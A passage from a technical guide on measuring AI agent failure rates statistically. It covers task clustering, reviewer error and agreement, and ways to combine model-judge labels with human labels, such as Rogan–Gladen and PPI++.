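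Suppose four tasks with five runs each produce 0, 0, 1 and 3 failures. The overall failure rate is 20%, or an average of one failure per task, and the tasks differ from that average by −1, −1, 0 and 2. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the standard error that accounts for grouping by task is √6/20, or 12.2 percentage points. The ordinary standard error, which treats all 20 runs as independent, is 8.9 points.

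This calculation relies on only four deviations, too few to estimate how much tasks differ. If each task had produced one fail, the clustered standard error would have been zero. With a single task it is always zero, because the task's average is the overall average. The method is least reliable when there are few tasks, which is also when ignoring the dependence is most harmful.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated data in which each task had its own success rate. Their settings imply an average correlation within a task of about 0.6. On small data sets, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval contained the true rate as often as it should. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task did so at every sample size. As in their tests on independent runs, that model used the same distributions that had generated the data, so the results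 may somewhat overstate its performance. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for small clustered samples.

### Planning by the number of sources

The severity of the problem in real evaluations depends on how similar tasks from the same source are. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on two benchmarks. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, contains school mathematics problems made from templates, with many versions of each template that differ in details such as the numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model attempt each problem 64 times, and each simulated evaluation used 16 of those attempts. Every evaluation had 100 problems, but Qiu varied the number of templates they came from.

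| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage after resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, while the actual spread of the estimates more than tripled. The last column comes from a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, which is the resampling counterpart of clustered standard errors. It worked well with 50 templates and tolerably with 20, but not with 10.

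Similarity between related tasks mattered less for coding agents. Qiu used public results for 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 Python code repositories. Differences between repositories accounted for a median of 3.4% of the variance, compared with about three-quarters for differences between templates in GSM-Symbolic. Taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories was as informative as taking about 26 tasks at random, and taking five from each of eight repositories was as informative as taking 40 at random. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, resampling whole repositories gave an interval that never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample.

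Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from other results, since a sample with few sources contains little information about how sources differ. The auditor then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per source. For ten problems from each of ten templates, this makes the interval 2.8 times as wide. On the concentrated samples, the correction restored coverage to 93–98% for the mathematics problems and 94–95% for the coding tasks. It did not work well for a score that counts a problem as failed only if all 16 attempts fail, where coverage was as low as 76%.

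Qiu recommends covering as many sources as possible and estimating ρ from earlier evaluations of other systems or from a pilot with at least 15 sources. On the coding tasks, results from three earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system almost as well as results from ten. An evaluator who wanted a standard deviation of at most 4 points on the mathematics test would need 50 templates with two problems each. With 20 templates, going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

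These predictions also corrected for the small number of sources in each benchmark. Without that correction, they were off by 13% to 35%, so the simple design effect is only a rough guide when a sample includes much of the available pool.

An auditor who runs the same kind of audit on each release can use the old labels as the pilot, but ρ depends on the agent as well as the tasks. Across the 129 coding systems, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. By the simple formula, 20 tasks from each of two repositories would give about as much information as 35 independent tasks if ρ were 0.007, and 17 if it were 0.073.

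Part of the repository effect came from task difficulty. When Qiu adjusted for it, the median ρ fell to 0.012. On a third benchmark, scores scattered widely when the mix of subjects and levels changed from sample to sample, and keeping the mix fixed removed the problem. An auditor who knows what share of real requests are refunds, bookings and complaints can do the same by sampling each kind in proportion.

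### When to run a task again

If tasks come from a log of real requests, a new task costs no more to label than an old one, and the auditor should label each task once. The calculation changes when someone has to build each task by hand. If a task costs c_task to build and each run costs c_label to label, then the most efficient number of runs per task is

m = √((c_task/c_label) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If a task takes three hours to build, a run takes 20 minutes to label, and runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, three runs per task is the most efficient choice. In 100 hours, that allows 25 tasks and 75 labels, which are as informative as about 38 independent runs. Running each task once would allow 30 tasks, equivalent to 30 independent runs, and running each task ten times would allow about 16 tasks, equivalent to 29.

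Repeated runs are also the right choice if the tasks in the sample are the whole population, as when a team only wants to know the failure rate on its 50 release tests. Differences between those tasks then add no uncertainty, because the team has all of them. For the agent that fails 60% of the time on a third of its tasks, ten runs of each test would give a standard error of about 1.3 points instead of 4.2. But the team can't present the result as the failure rate on other tasks.

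A team has to run a task more than once to find out whether an agent that passed it would pass three times in a row. Estimating ρ within a task also requires at least two runs on some of the tasks. A team could run every task once and repeat a random 50 of them, which would show roughly how consistent the agent is without using most of the labels on repeats.

### What reviewer errors do to a low failure rate

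Independent runs still give the wrong answer if the labels are wrong. Two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the reviewer labels fail, and specificity is the share of true passes that the reviewer labels pass. With a true failure rate of p, the expected share of fail labels is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% labels 1,000 runs with a true failure rate of 2%, the reviewer catches 18 of the 20 failures but also fails 49 of the 980 good runs. The measured failure rate is then 6.7%, and only 27% of the 67 runs labelled as failures really failed.

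| True failure rate | Share of runs labelled fail | Share of those labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 8% |

These errors partly cancel for an agent that fails often, and they cancel exactly at a true failure rate of one in three. Nearly all of a reliable agent's runs are passes, so the reviewer has many chances to record a false failure and few to miss a real one. Even an agent that never fails would appear to fail 5% of the time.

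More labels make this worse in a sense, because they narrow the interval around the wrong number. With 7 fails in 100 labels, the Wilson interval is 3.4% to 13.7%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. With 10,000 labels, the interval would be about 6.2% to 7.2%, and an auditor might well trust it more.

Reviewer errors also affect the zero-failure test. If the limit is 5%, an agent needs 59 pass labels and no fail labels to pass. With a specificity of 95%, the reviewer wrongly fails 5% of successful runs, so a flawless agent would pass the test only about 5% of the time. Missed failures have a smaller effect on the sample size. If the reviewer never fails a successful run but catches only 90% of failures, a limit of 1% requires 332 pass labels instead of 299.

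Having a second reviewer reread the suspected failures partly corrects the problem with little extra work. In the example, that reviewer would read 67 runs, not 1,000. If the second reviewer is just as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently, about 19 fail labels will remain, 16 of them real failures, and the reported rate falls to 1.9%. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because both reviewers may mislabel the same confusing runs. Rereading only the fails can also only lower the rate, which favors a company that wants a good result, so the auditor should have someone reread a random sample of the passes too. Once the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are known, the auditor can also correct the reported rate with a formula.

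### How often reviewers agree

There is more evidence on how often reviewers agree about agent runs than on how often they are right. Rosset and colleagues report that the experts behind *AgentRewardBench* agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students watched each of 931 runs by phone-operating agents, and pairs of them agreed on 88.4% of success labels. For *LocalLSTC* (2026), two people labeled several features of 185 computer-use runs and agreed 87.6% of the time on whether any of the labels applied.

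Simple agreement can be misleading when most runs have the same outcome. If two reviewers each failed a random 2% of runs without reading them, they would still agree 96% of the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the *LocalLSTC* data, κ was 0.75. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, three experts independently labelled the same 100 runs, and their agreement was 0.78 on a version of κ for more than two reviewers.

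*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) shows why both raw agreement and κ matter. Two annotators independently labelled 30% of the long runs from each of three agents. They agreed on 89.2% of the judgements for one agent and 98.6% for another. The κ values, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.77 and 0.86. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement for the first agent and 90% for the second, whose runs nearly all had the same outcome.

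The rate at which two reviewers agree gives a rough idea of their accuracy. If they make mistakes independently and each is right with probability a, on passes and fails alike, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 88.4% then implies that each is right about 94% of the time. Reviewers with that accuracy would report a failure rate of about 8% for an agent whose true rate is 2%, so the figures in the worked example are not especially pessimistic.

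The calculation could be wrong in either direction. If reviewers often make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Rosset and colleagues describe failures that appear only briefly in one screenshot deep inside a run, and two reviewers can easily both miss one. Rosset and colleagues also rejected some runs that *AgentRewardBench*'s experts had called successful, though partly because they applied their own guidelines.

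However, failures are common in many of these test sets. In the phone-agent set, 47% of runs were failures, and 56 of the 100 runs in *MM-ToolSandBox* failed by majority vote. A highly reliable agent probably produces many runs that are clearly fine, and reviewers may wrongly fail far fewer of those. An auditor would need to know reviewers' specificity on an agent that fails 2% of the time, but none of these studies measured it.

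Agreement between reviewers also depends on how detailed their labels have to be. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three AI models labelling the behaviour of coding agents agreed well on broad kinds of action and less well on finer categories. A breakdown by failure mode is therefore likely to be less reliable than the overall failure rate.

### More runs or more reviewers

With money for 1,000 labels, an auditor could have one person read each of 1,000 runs or three people read each of 333. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied this choice for comparisons between models in *Forest vs Tree*. They built a simulator based on data sets in which several people had labelled each item. It generates ratings from a pool of people and from two models, one that matches the people and one that is slightly off. The researchers then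 varied the number of items and raters per item, and looked for the smallest total number of ratings at which a statistical test could tell the models apart.

The study used five data sets: social media comments labelled for toxicity, chatbot conversations labelled for safety, text labelled for offensiveness by people in 21 countries, and answers to two questions about job-related tweets. The best way to spend the budget depended mostly on the measure used. Majority-vote accuracy uses only the most common answer for each item. Total variation compares the whole spread of answers, so it treats a comment that 55% of people find toxic differently from one that 95% find toxic.

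| Data | Majority-vote accuracy: smallest budget (raters per item) | Total variation: smallest budget (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) say that three to five raters per item are often not enough, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be sufficient. The table supports this for measures of the spread of opinion. For majority-vote accuracy, they recommend more items over more raters. The table supports this too, since one or two raters per item were best on four of the five data sets, but two of those four needed 2,500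 ratings.

The figure of 1,000 ratings is a poor guide to how many labels an audit needs. It is the number needed to tell apart two simulated models, and a smaller difference between them would require more. At 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments, and eight runs are too few for a useful estimate of an agent's failure rate, no matter how many people read each one. The researchers did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they say was beyond their budget.

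Earlier results are also mixed. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), from the same group, found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons more reproducible for the same budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies ranked systems more consistently when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents.

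When the criterion for failure is clear, the design effect can be used to calculate how much extra labels on the same run reduce random error. If reviewers mark about the same share of runs as failures, the correlation between two people's labels of one run is roughly κ. At a κ of 0.78, three labels on each of 100 runs give about the same precision as 117 labels on separate runs. This favours using one reviewer per run, although extra reviewers can correct labelling mistakes, which extra runs can't do.

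With 1,000 labels, a team can label 1,000 runs once each or have three reviewers label each of 333 runs and take the majority vote. Suppose each reviewer has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and reviewers make errors independently. At a true failure rate of 2%, single labels give an expected estimate of 6.7%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. Majority votes are clearly better, giving 2.7% with a standard error of 0.9 points. At a true rate of 20%, the two methods are about equally good, because single labels give 22% with a standard error of 1.3 points and majority votes give 20% with a standard error of 2.2 points. Second readings therefore matter most for reliable agents, and rereading only the fails and a sample of the passes takes far fewer readings than having three people read everything.

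These calculations still ignore the dependence between labels from the same reviewer. Suppose five people each label 100 different runs, and a typical reviewer's fail rate differs from the group's average of 10% by about 4 points because some are stricter. The correlation between labels from the same reviewer is then only about 0.02. But with 100 labels per reviewer, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3, so the 500 labels give about as much information as 168 independent ones. Having 50 people label ten runs each would give a much more precise estimate of what reviewers in general would decide.

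A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), tested this on real ratings. The toxic comments had been split into batches of 20, and the same raters labelled every comment in a batch. When the simulation ignored this grouping, 500 ratings were enough to tell the two models apart on most measures. It took between 1,000 and 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch and its raters together. Toxicity is more a matter of opinion than whether an agent booked the right flight, so the effect may be smaller for agents. Auditors can check by giving each reviewer a random share of the runs and comparing the reviewers' fail rates.

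### Clear criteria and the single trusted expert

Some practitioners would say that most disagreement between reviewers is avoidable, because one expert who knows the product can decide what counts as a failure, and other people will reach the same verdicts if the criteria are clear enough.

Clear criteria seem to help reviewers agree. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of whether computer-use agents plan safely, two annotators applied a safety criterion written for each case and agreed on 210 of 216 runs. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators judged whether web agents had succeeded properly or by luck. They disagreed on five of 200 runs and couldn't decide on one. The 200 runs included 100 from each of a model judge's two categories, so the annotators could not have agreed this often just by giving every run the same label.

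Both results are well above the roughly 88% in the studies of phone and computer agents. But the tasks and reviewers also differed, so the criteria may not explain all of the gap. The *LPS-Bench* annotators were insiders with experience in agent safety, and people with similar training may share blind spots.

Even this level of agreement leaves a lot of error at low failure rates. Agreement on 210 of 216 runs implies an accuracy of about 98.6%, under the same assumptions as before. At that accuracy, a true failure rate of 2% would be reported as 3.4%, and about 40% of the fail labels would be wrong. Both studies excluded unresolved runs when comparing people with a model judge. That is reasonable for testing a judge, but an auditor can't discard them. The six disputed runs in *LPS-Bench* are 2.8% of the sample, so they would outnumber all the failures of an agent with a 2% failure rate. An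 auditor who can't resolve such runs should report the failure rate with and without them.

Using a single expert avoids disagreements over where to draw the line between pass and fail, which helps when a developer is tuning an agent and needs consistent decisions quickly. But the expert can still overlook failures, as annotators working for Rosset and colleagues did, and there are no other labels to check against. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses labels from one software engineer for 40 runs, and notes that it therefore can't report agreement between annotators.

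An expert can also be inconsistent over time, like the practitioners who changed their criteria while grading. One way to check is to mix 50 runs the expert has already labelled back into the pile a few weeks later, without the old labels. If the expert reverses three of them (6%), the labels are too noisy to estimate a 2% failure rate, though not a 30% one. The check takes about 17 hours and won't reveal failures the expert misses both times. A second person who independently reads a random share of the runs may catch some of those.

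## Using a model judge to make human labels go further

A model judge can mark thousands of runs pass or fail for far less than it costs to have people read them. Its mistakes make its fail count a poor estimate of the failure rate, and more judge labels don't fix that. But if people label a random sample of the runs, an auditor can measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them. The resulting confidence interval is valid and usually narrower than one from the human labels alone. It narrows more the more closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, but the gain is often small for an agent that rarely fails.

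### What goes wrong with the judge's own count

GLIDE had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the 568 expert-labelled R-Judge runs. The judge called 65.5% of them unsafe, while the experts called 52.5% unsafe. With 568 labels, the textbook 90% interval around the judge's figure is about 62% to 69%, well above the experts' rate.

The judge gave a usable verdict on 566 runs, and the correlation between its labels and the experts' was 0.59. It flagged 274 of the 297 unsafe runs (92% sensitivity) and passed 172 of the 269 safe ones (64% specificity). Of its 120 errors, 97 were false alarms.

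Researchers often check a judge on a small human sample, report high agreement, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against this. In simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest, for many agreement measures, when agreement was "almost perfect". For Cohen's κ on yes-or-no labels, the risk shrank but did not disappear.

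### Correcting for the judge's error rates

The oldest correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If p is the true failure rate, the share of runs that the judge fails is

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

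and solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

p = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise even if the agent never failed. The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates failures from passes. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random, whose labels can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

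The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, the runs that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose people label 200 random runs, with these results:

| | Judge: fail | Judge: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Person: fail | 18 | 2 |
| Person: pass | 9 | 171 |

The judge's sensitivity is 18/20, or 90%, and its specificity is 171/180, or 95%. Suppose it marks 14.5% of 10,000 further runs that nobody has read as failures. The corrected failure rate is (14.5% − 5%)/(90% − 5%), or 11.2%.

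Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine this correction with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They count "correct" as the positive class. Rewritten for failures, their variance formula is

(q(1 − q)/N + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m_fail + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_pass) / J²,

where N is the number of runs that only the judge labelled, and m_fail and m_pass are the numbers of fails and passes in the calibration set. More judge labels shrink only the first term. The other two shrink only when people label more runs.

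In the example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone, with 20 fails, give a standard error of 2.1 points, so adding 10,000 judge labels makes the estimate barely more precise.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference gets more out of the same data. In its basic form, it takes the judge's fail rate on the large pool and adds a correction measured on the runs that people have read:

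estimate = judge's rate on the pool + (human rate − judge's rate on the human-labelled runs).

Here, that is 14.5% + (10% − 13.5%), or 11.0%. If the human-labelled runs are a random sample of the pool, the judge's rate on them will on average equal its rate on the whole pool. The judge's two rates then cancel on average, leaving the human rate, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is.

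The judge's rate on 10,000 runs varies very little from sample to sample, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. The human and judge labels matched on 189 of the 200 runs, so the difference between them is zero on those runs and varies less than the human labels themselves. This reduces the standard error to 1.7 points.

A refinement called PPI++ also chooses how much weight to give the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in a form equivalent to

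estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the pool − judge's rate on the human-labelled runs).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. When the Rogan–Gladen estimate uses the same calibration set, it also has this form, with λ equal to 1/J. In the example, 1/J is 1.18, so Rogan–Gladen gives an imperfect judge more weight than the basic method does.

The best λ is the one that minimises the variance. Write σ_H and σ_J for the standard deviations of the human and judge labels, and r for the correlation between them. With a very large pool, each human-labelled run contributes a variance of

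σ_H² − 2λrσ_Hσ_J + λ²σ_J².

This is smallest when λ = rσ_H/σ_J, where it equals σ_H²(1 − r²). In the example, r is 0.75 and the best λ is about 0.64.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's count, uncorrected | 14.5% | 0.4 |
| 200 human labels alone | 10.0% | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 11.2% | 2.0 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 11.0% | 1.7 |
| PPI++ | 10.6% | 1.4 |

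The judge's own count has the smallest standard error because the standard error leaves out the judge's bias. Among the methods that use human labels, PPI++ is the most precise. All the corrected estimates treat the human labels as correct, so they reproduce any errors the reviewers make.

### The limit on what a judge can add

Because the smallest possible variance with a very large pool is σ_H²(1 − r²) divided by the number of human labels, a judge can multiply the value of those labels by at most

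1/(1 − r²).

A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 human labels worth at most 133, while 0.7 makes them worth at most 196 and 0.9 at most 526. The gain stays small until the correlation is high because it depends on the square of the correlation.

In its R-Judge experiment on real agent runs, GLIDE tested three ways of combining 100 human labels with the judge's labels on the whole set. All three gave intervals that contained the true rate about as often as intended. The best one was as precise on average as 157 human labels alone, which would narrow a 90% interval from about ±8.2 percentage points to ±6.6. If each run took 20 minutes to read, labeling the additional 57 runs by hand would have taken 19 hours.

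The limit for a correlation of 0.59 is 154 labels, but the formula gives only about 140 for a pool this small. The best method reached 157 by also choosing more carefully which runs to label.

An auditor can use the same mathematics to plan. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n*, the number of human labels that would be enough without a judge. With N runs labelled by the judge, of which people also label a share π, the plan is precise enough when

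1/n* = (1/N) × (1 + (1 − r²)(1 − π)/π).

If n* is 200 and r² is 0.7, an auditor with 2,000 judge labels needs 65 human labels. Adding more judge labels can't reduce that below n*(1 − r²), which is 60. But an r² of 0.7 is twice what GLIDE found on R-Judge. If r² is 0.35, the auditor needs 135 human labels, about a third fewer than the 200 needed without a judge.

Arawjo suggests that a judge needs an r² of at least 0.4 to be worthwhile, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. A judge can make 100 human labels as informative as at most 167 when r² is 0.4, and at most 125 when it is 0.2. The judge on R-Judge falls between the two thresholds. Whether it is worth using depends on how expensive human labels are, and a team that pays experts to read hour-long runs might reasonably accept a weaker judge than Arawjo would.

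As with any final test, the team has to measure r on labels it didn't use to write or refine the judge's prompt.

### When the correction costs more than it saves

Lee and colleagues give an example in which calibration seems to need few labels. Their judge fails 70% of bad answers and passes 90% of good ones. They say that if it passes 30% of all answers, about 200 calibration labels, split equally between good and bad answers, give a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

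This case is unusual because a judge with those error rates passes 30% of answers only if every answer is bad, so the corrected pass rate is exactly zero. The interval can't extend below zero, and cutting it off there removes about half its width. Even then, the interval from their published formula is about 13 points wide with 200 labels and drops below 10 points only with about 360.

If the same judge instead passes half the answers, the corrected pass rate is 33% and the interval is no longer cut off. Narrowing the interval to 10 points takes about 880 calibration labels if they are split equally between good and bad answers. Labelling a random sample and ignoring the judge would take about 340. Lee and colleagues propose using a pilot sample to decide how to divide the calibration labels, but even the best division needs about 700 here.

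The reason is that Rogan–Gladen leans on the judge however weak it is. When the calibration set is a random sample and the pool is very large, the variance of the corrected estimate is

(1 − r²)/r²

times the variance of the human labels alone. The judge therefore pays only if r² is above 0.5, or r above about 0.71. In this example r² is 0.32, so the correction more than doubles the variance.

A judge that is equally accurate on passes and fails needs 85% accuracy to break even with using human labels alone when the failure rate is 50%, 93% when it is 10%, and 99% when it is 1%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test for judges.

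The correction can also make rankings worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena over 100 random splits of the data, using 10% of each split for calibration. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores matched the full human ranking in 86% of splits, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%, because the small calibration set added noise. The correction helped when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, raising the share of splits that matched from zero to 37%.

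With PPI++, the judge from the example, which has an r² of 0.32, would reduce the number of human labels the auditor needs from 340 to about 230. As a judge gets worse, the best λ approaches zero and the PPI++ estimate approaches the one from human labels alone, whereas the 1/J factor in Rogan–Gladen grows without limit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ to be more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no labels. So an auditor with a random sample of human labels has little reason to use Rogan–Gladen.

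PPI++ estimates λ from the same human labels, and the estimate is unreliable when there are few of them. Arawjo stabilises it by moving λ towards a target calculated from the labelled data, and the accompanying software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

### Why judges help less when failures are rare

The correlation between judge and human labels isn't a fixed property of the judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula that connects it to the judge's error rates:

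r² = J² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)),

where p is the true failure rate and q is the share of runs the judge fails. Take a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the same error rates as in the calibration table.

| True failure rate | Correlation | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 363 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 306 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 226 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 169 |
| 2% | 0.48 | 129 |
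| 1% | 0.36 | 115 |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row. But when failures are rare, most of its flags are false alarms, as with human reviewers, so a flag is only weak evidence that a person would fail the run.

This weakens the case for model judges when failures are rare, which is when the most human labels are needed. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within half its value takes about 1,500 human labels, as calculated earlier, and would still take about 1,300 with this judge and a very large pool. Few auditors need help measuring a 50% failure rate, where the same judge would cut the number of human labels by 72%.

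A developer who wants a judge for a reliable agent should reduce the judge's false alarms first. At a 1% failure rate, raising this judge's sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the limit only from 115 to 119 labels, while raising its specificity from 95% to 99.5% increases the limit to 236. False alarms are also a problem on R-Judge, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged more than a third of the safe runs. If it kept its error rates there on an agent that was unsafe 1% of the time, using it as a judge would make 100 human labels worth only 101.

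### Choosing which runs people read

So far, people have labelled a simple random sample of runs. An auditor who already has the judge's labels can instead favour runs where human labels add the most information, as long as every run has a known chance of selection.

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. The overall failure rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by the groups' sizes. The most efficient plan, called Neyman allocation, assigns labels to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. A group in which nearly every run passes needs fewer labels than its size suggests.

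The judge's verdict can define the groups. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 13.5% of the runs, and two-thirds of those are real failures. Only 1.2% of the runs it passes are failures. A random sample of 200 runs would contain about 27 flagged runs, while Neyman allocation assigns 82 of the 200 labels to flagged runs and 118 to runs the judge passed. The standard error falls to 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for PPI++ on a random sample and 2.1 for human labels alone.

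The auditor shouldn't use too many of the human labels on flagged runs. The 118 runs that the judge passed will contain only one or two failures on average, and each failure adds about 0.7 percentage points to the estimate. If people read only flagged runs, the auditor would learn nothing about the failures that the judge misses.

On R-Judge, GLIDE grouped the runs by application, such as finance, programming and the web, and again gave more labels to the groups where labels would help more. This was the method worth 157 labels. Kim calculated how many fewer labels an auditor needs when people read a larger share of the kinds of runs where the judge is weaker. If half of 1,000 runs are of a kind with an r² of 0.8 and half are of a kind with an r² of 0.3, people can match the precision of 200 human labels by reading 94 runs, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. They would need to read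 about 101 if they read the same share of both kinds.

Kim found savings of up to 12.9% when r² was 0.8 for one kind of run and 0.1 for the other, but barely 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3. These savings are small compared with the gain from grouping runs by the judge's verdict, because Kim's calculation uses the same variance in human labels for both kinds of run. Grouping helps most when the groups have very different failure rates.

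Active sampling goes further and gives each run its own chance of selection. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of ASI for Mean Estimation* describes a method that makes a run more likely to be read when the judge is less reliable on it. People will then read a disproportionate number of difficult runs, so the method divides each correction by the run's chance of selection, π:

estimate = judge's rate on the pool + (1/N) × Σ (human label − judge's label)/π,

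where N is the number of runs in the pool, the sum covers the runs that people have read, and a fail counts as 1. If a run had a 5% chance of selection, its correction counts 20 times, standing in for similar runs that nobody read.

GLIDE simulated this with a budget of 200 human labels and a pool of 4,400 runs. The judge's labels narrowed the interval noticeably only when their correlation with the human labels was above about 0.4. At 0.9, they more than doubled the value of the human labels. But the simulation gave the sampler the judge's exact unreliability on every run, which an auditor wouldn't have.

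The auditor might use the judge's stated confidence to choose which runs people label. GLIDE did this on R-Judge, where active sampling was only slightly better than PPI++ on a random sample. When the judge is confidently wrong, a single human label can shift the estimate substantially. For example, if a run in a pool of 4,400 has a 1% chance of selection, and a person reads it and disagrees with the judge, that label moves the estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

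The auditor also has to fix the selection rule before seeing the human labels. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work applying prediction-powered methods to AI evaluation assumes that earlier labels don't affect which items people judge next. Newer versions of the methods allow earlier labels to guide the selection, but they use different formulas.

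### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

The limit of 1/(1 − r²) exists because the auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates from the same human labels that measure the failure rate. If the error rates were already known, judge labels could replace human ones almost without limit. Under Shen and colleagues' formulas, 100 human labels and 2,000 judge labels with an r² of 0.35 give an estimate as precise as 150 human labels would alone, or 800 if the error rates were known.

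Nobody knows a judge's error rates exactly, so Shen and colleagues restrict them to a plausible range. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed labels most likely. Sensitivity and specificity must lie within 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from the human-labelled runs. This stops a small sample from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates.

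They tested it on a classifier of toxic comments and on a chatbot's unsafe replies, but not on agent runs. The mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods. Since this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. A version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels.

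In return, the auditor accepts some bias, which more data won't remove if the limits are wrong. Suppose an auditor relies on error rates from an earlier project and has a huge number of judge labels. The agent fails 2% of the time, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it marks 6.7% of the runs as failures. If the auditor wrongly assumes a specificity of 97%, the corrected failure rate is 4.3%, more than double the true rate. Wrongly assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead gives 2.3%, which is close to the true rate. Shen and colleagues prove that, in general, errors in the assumed false-alarm rate dominate when failures are rare.

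### Reusing old human labels for a new agent

A team that releases a new version of its agent every month would like to calibrate the judge only once. The Rogan–Gladen correction seems to allow this, because sensitivity and specificity describe the judge and not the agent. The team could run the judge on each new version and reuse the original correction without collecting new human labels.

Lee and colleagues defend this kind of reuse. They assume that the judge's error rates on good and bad answers are the same in the calibration set and the new data, and that only the share of good answers changes. In one of their simulated cases, 25% of the calibration answers and 50% of the new answers are bad. The judge again fails 70% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, so it fails 25% of the calibration answers, which happens to be the correct share, and 40% of the new ones.

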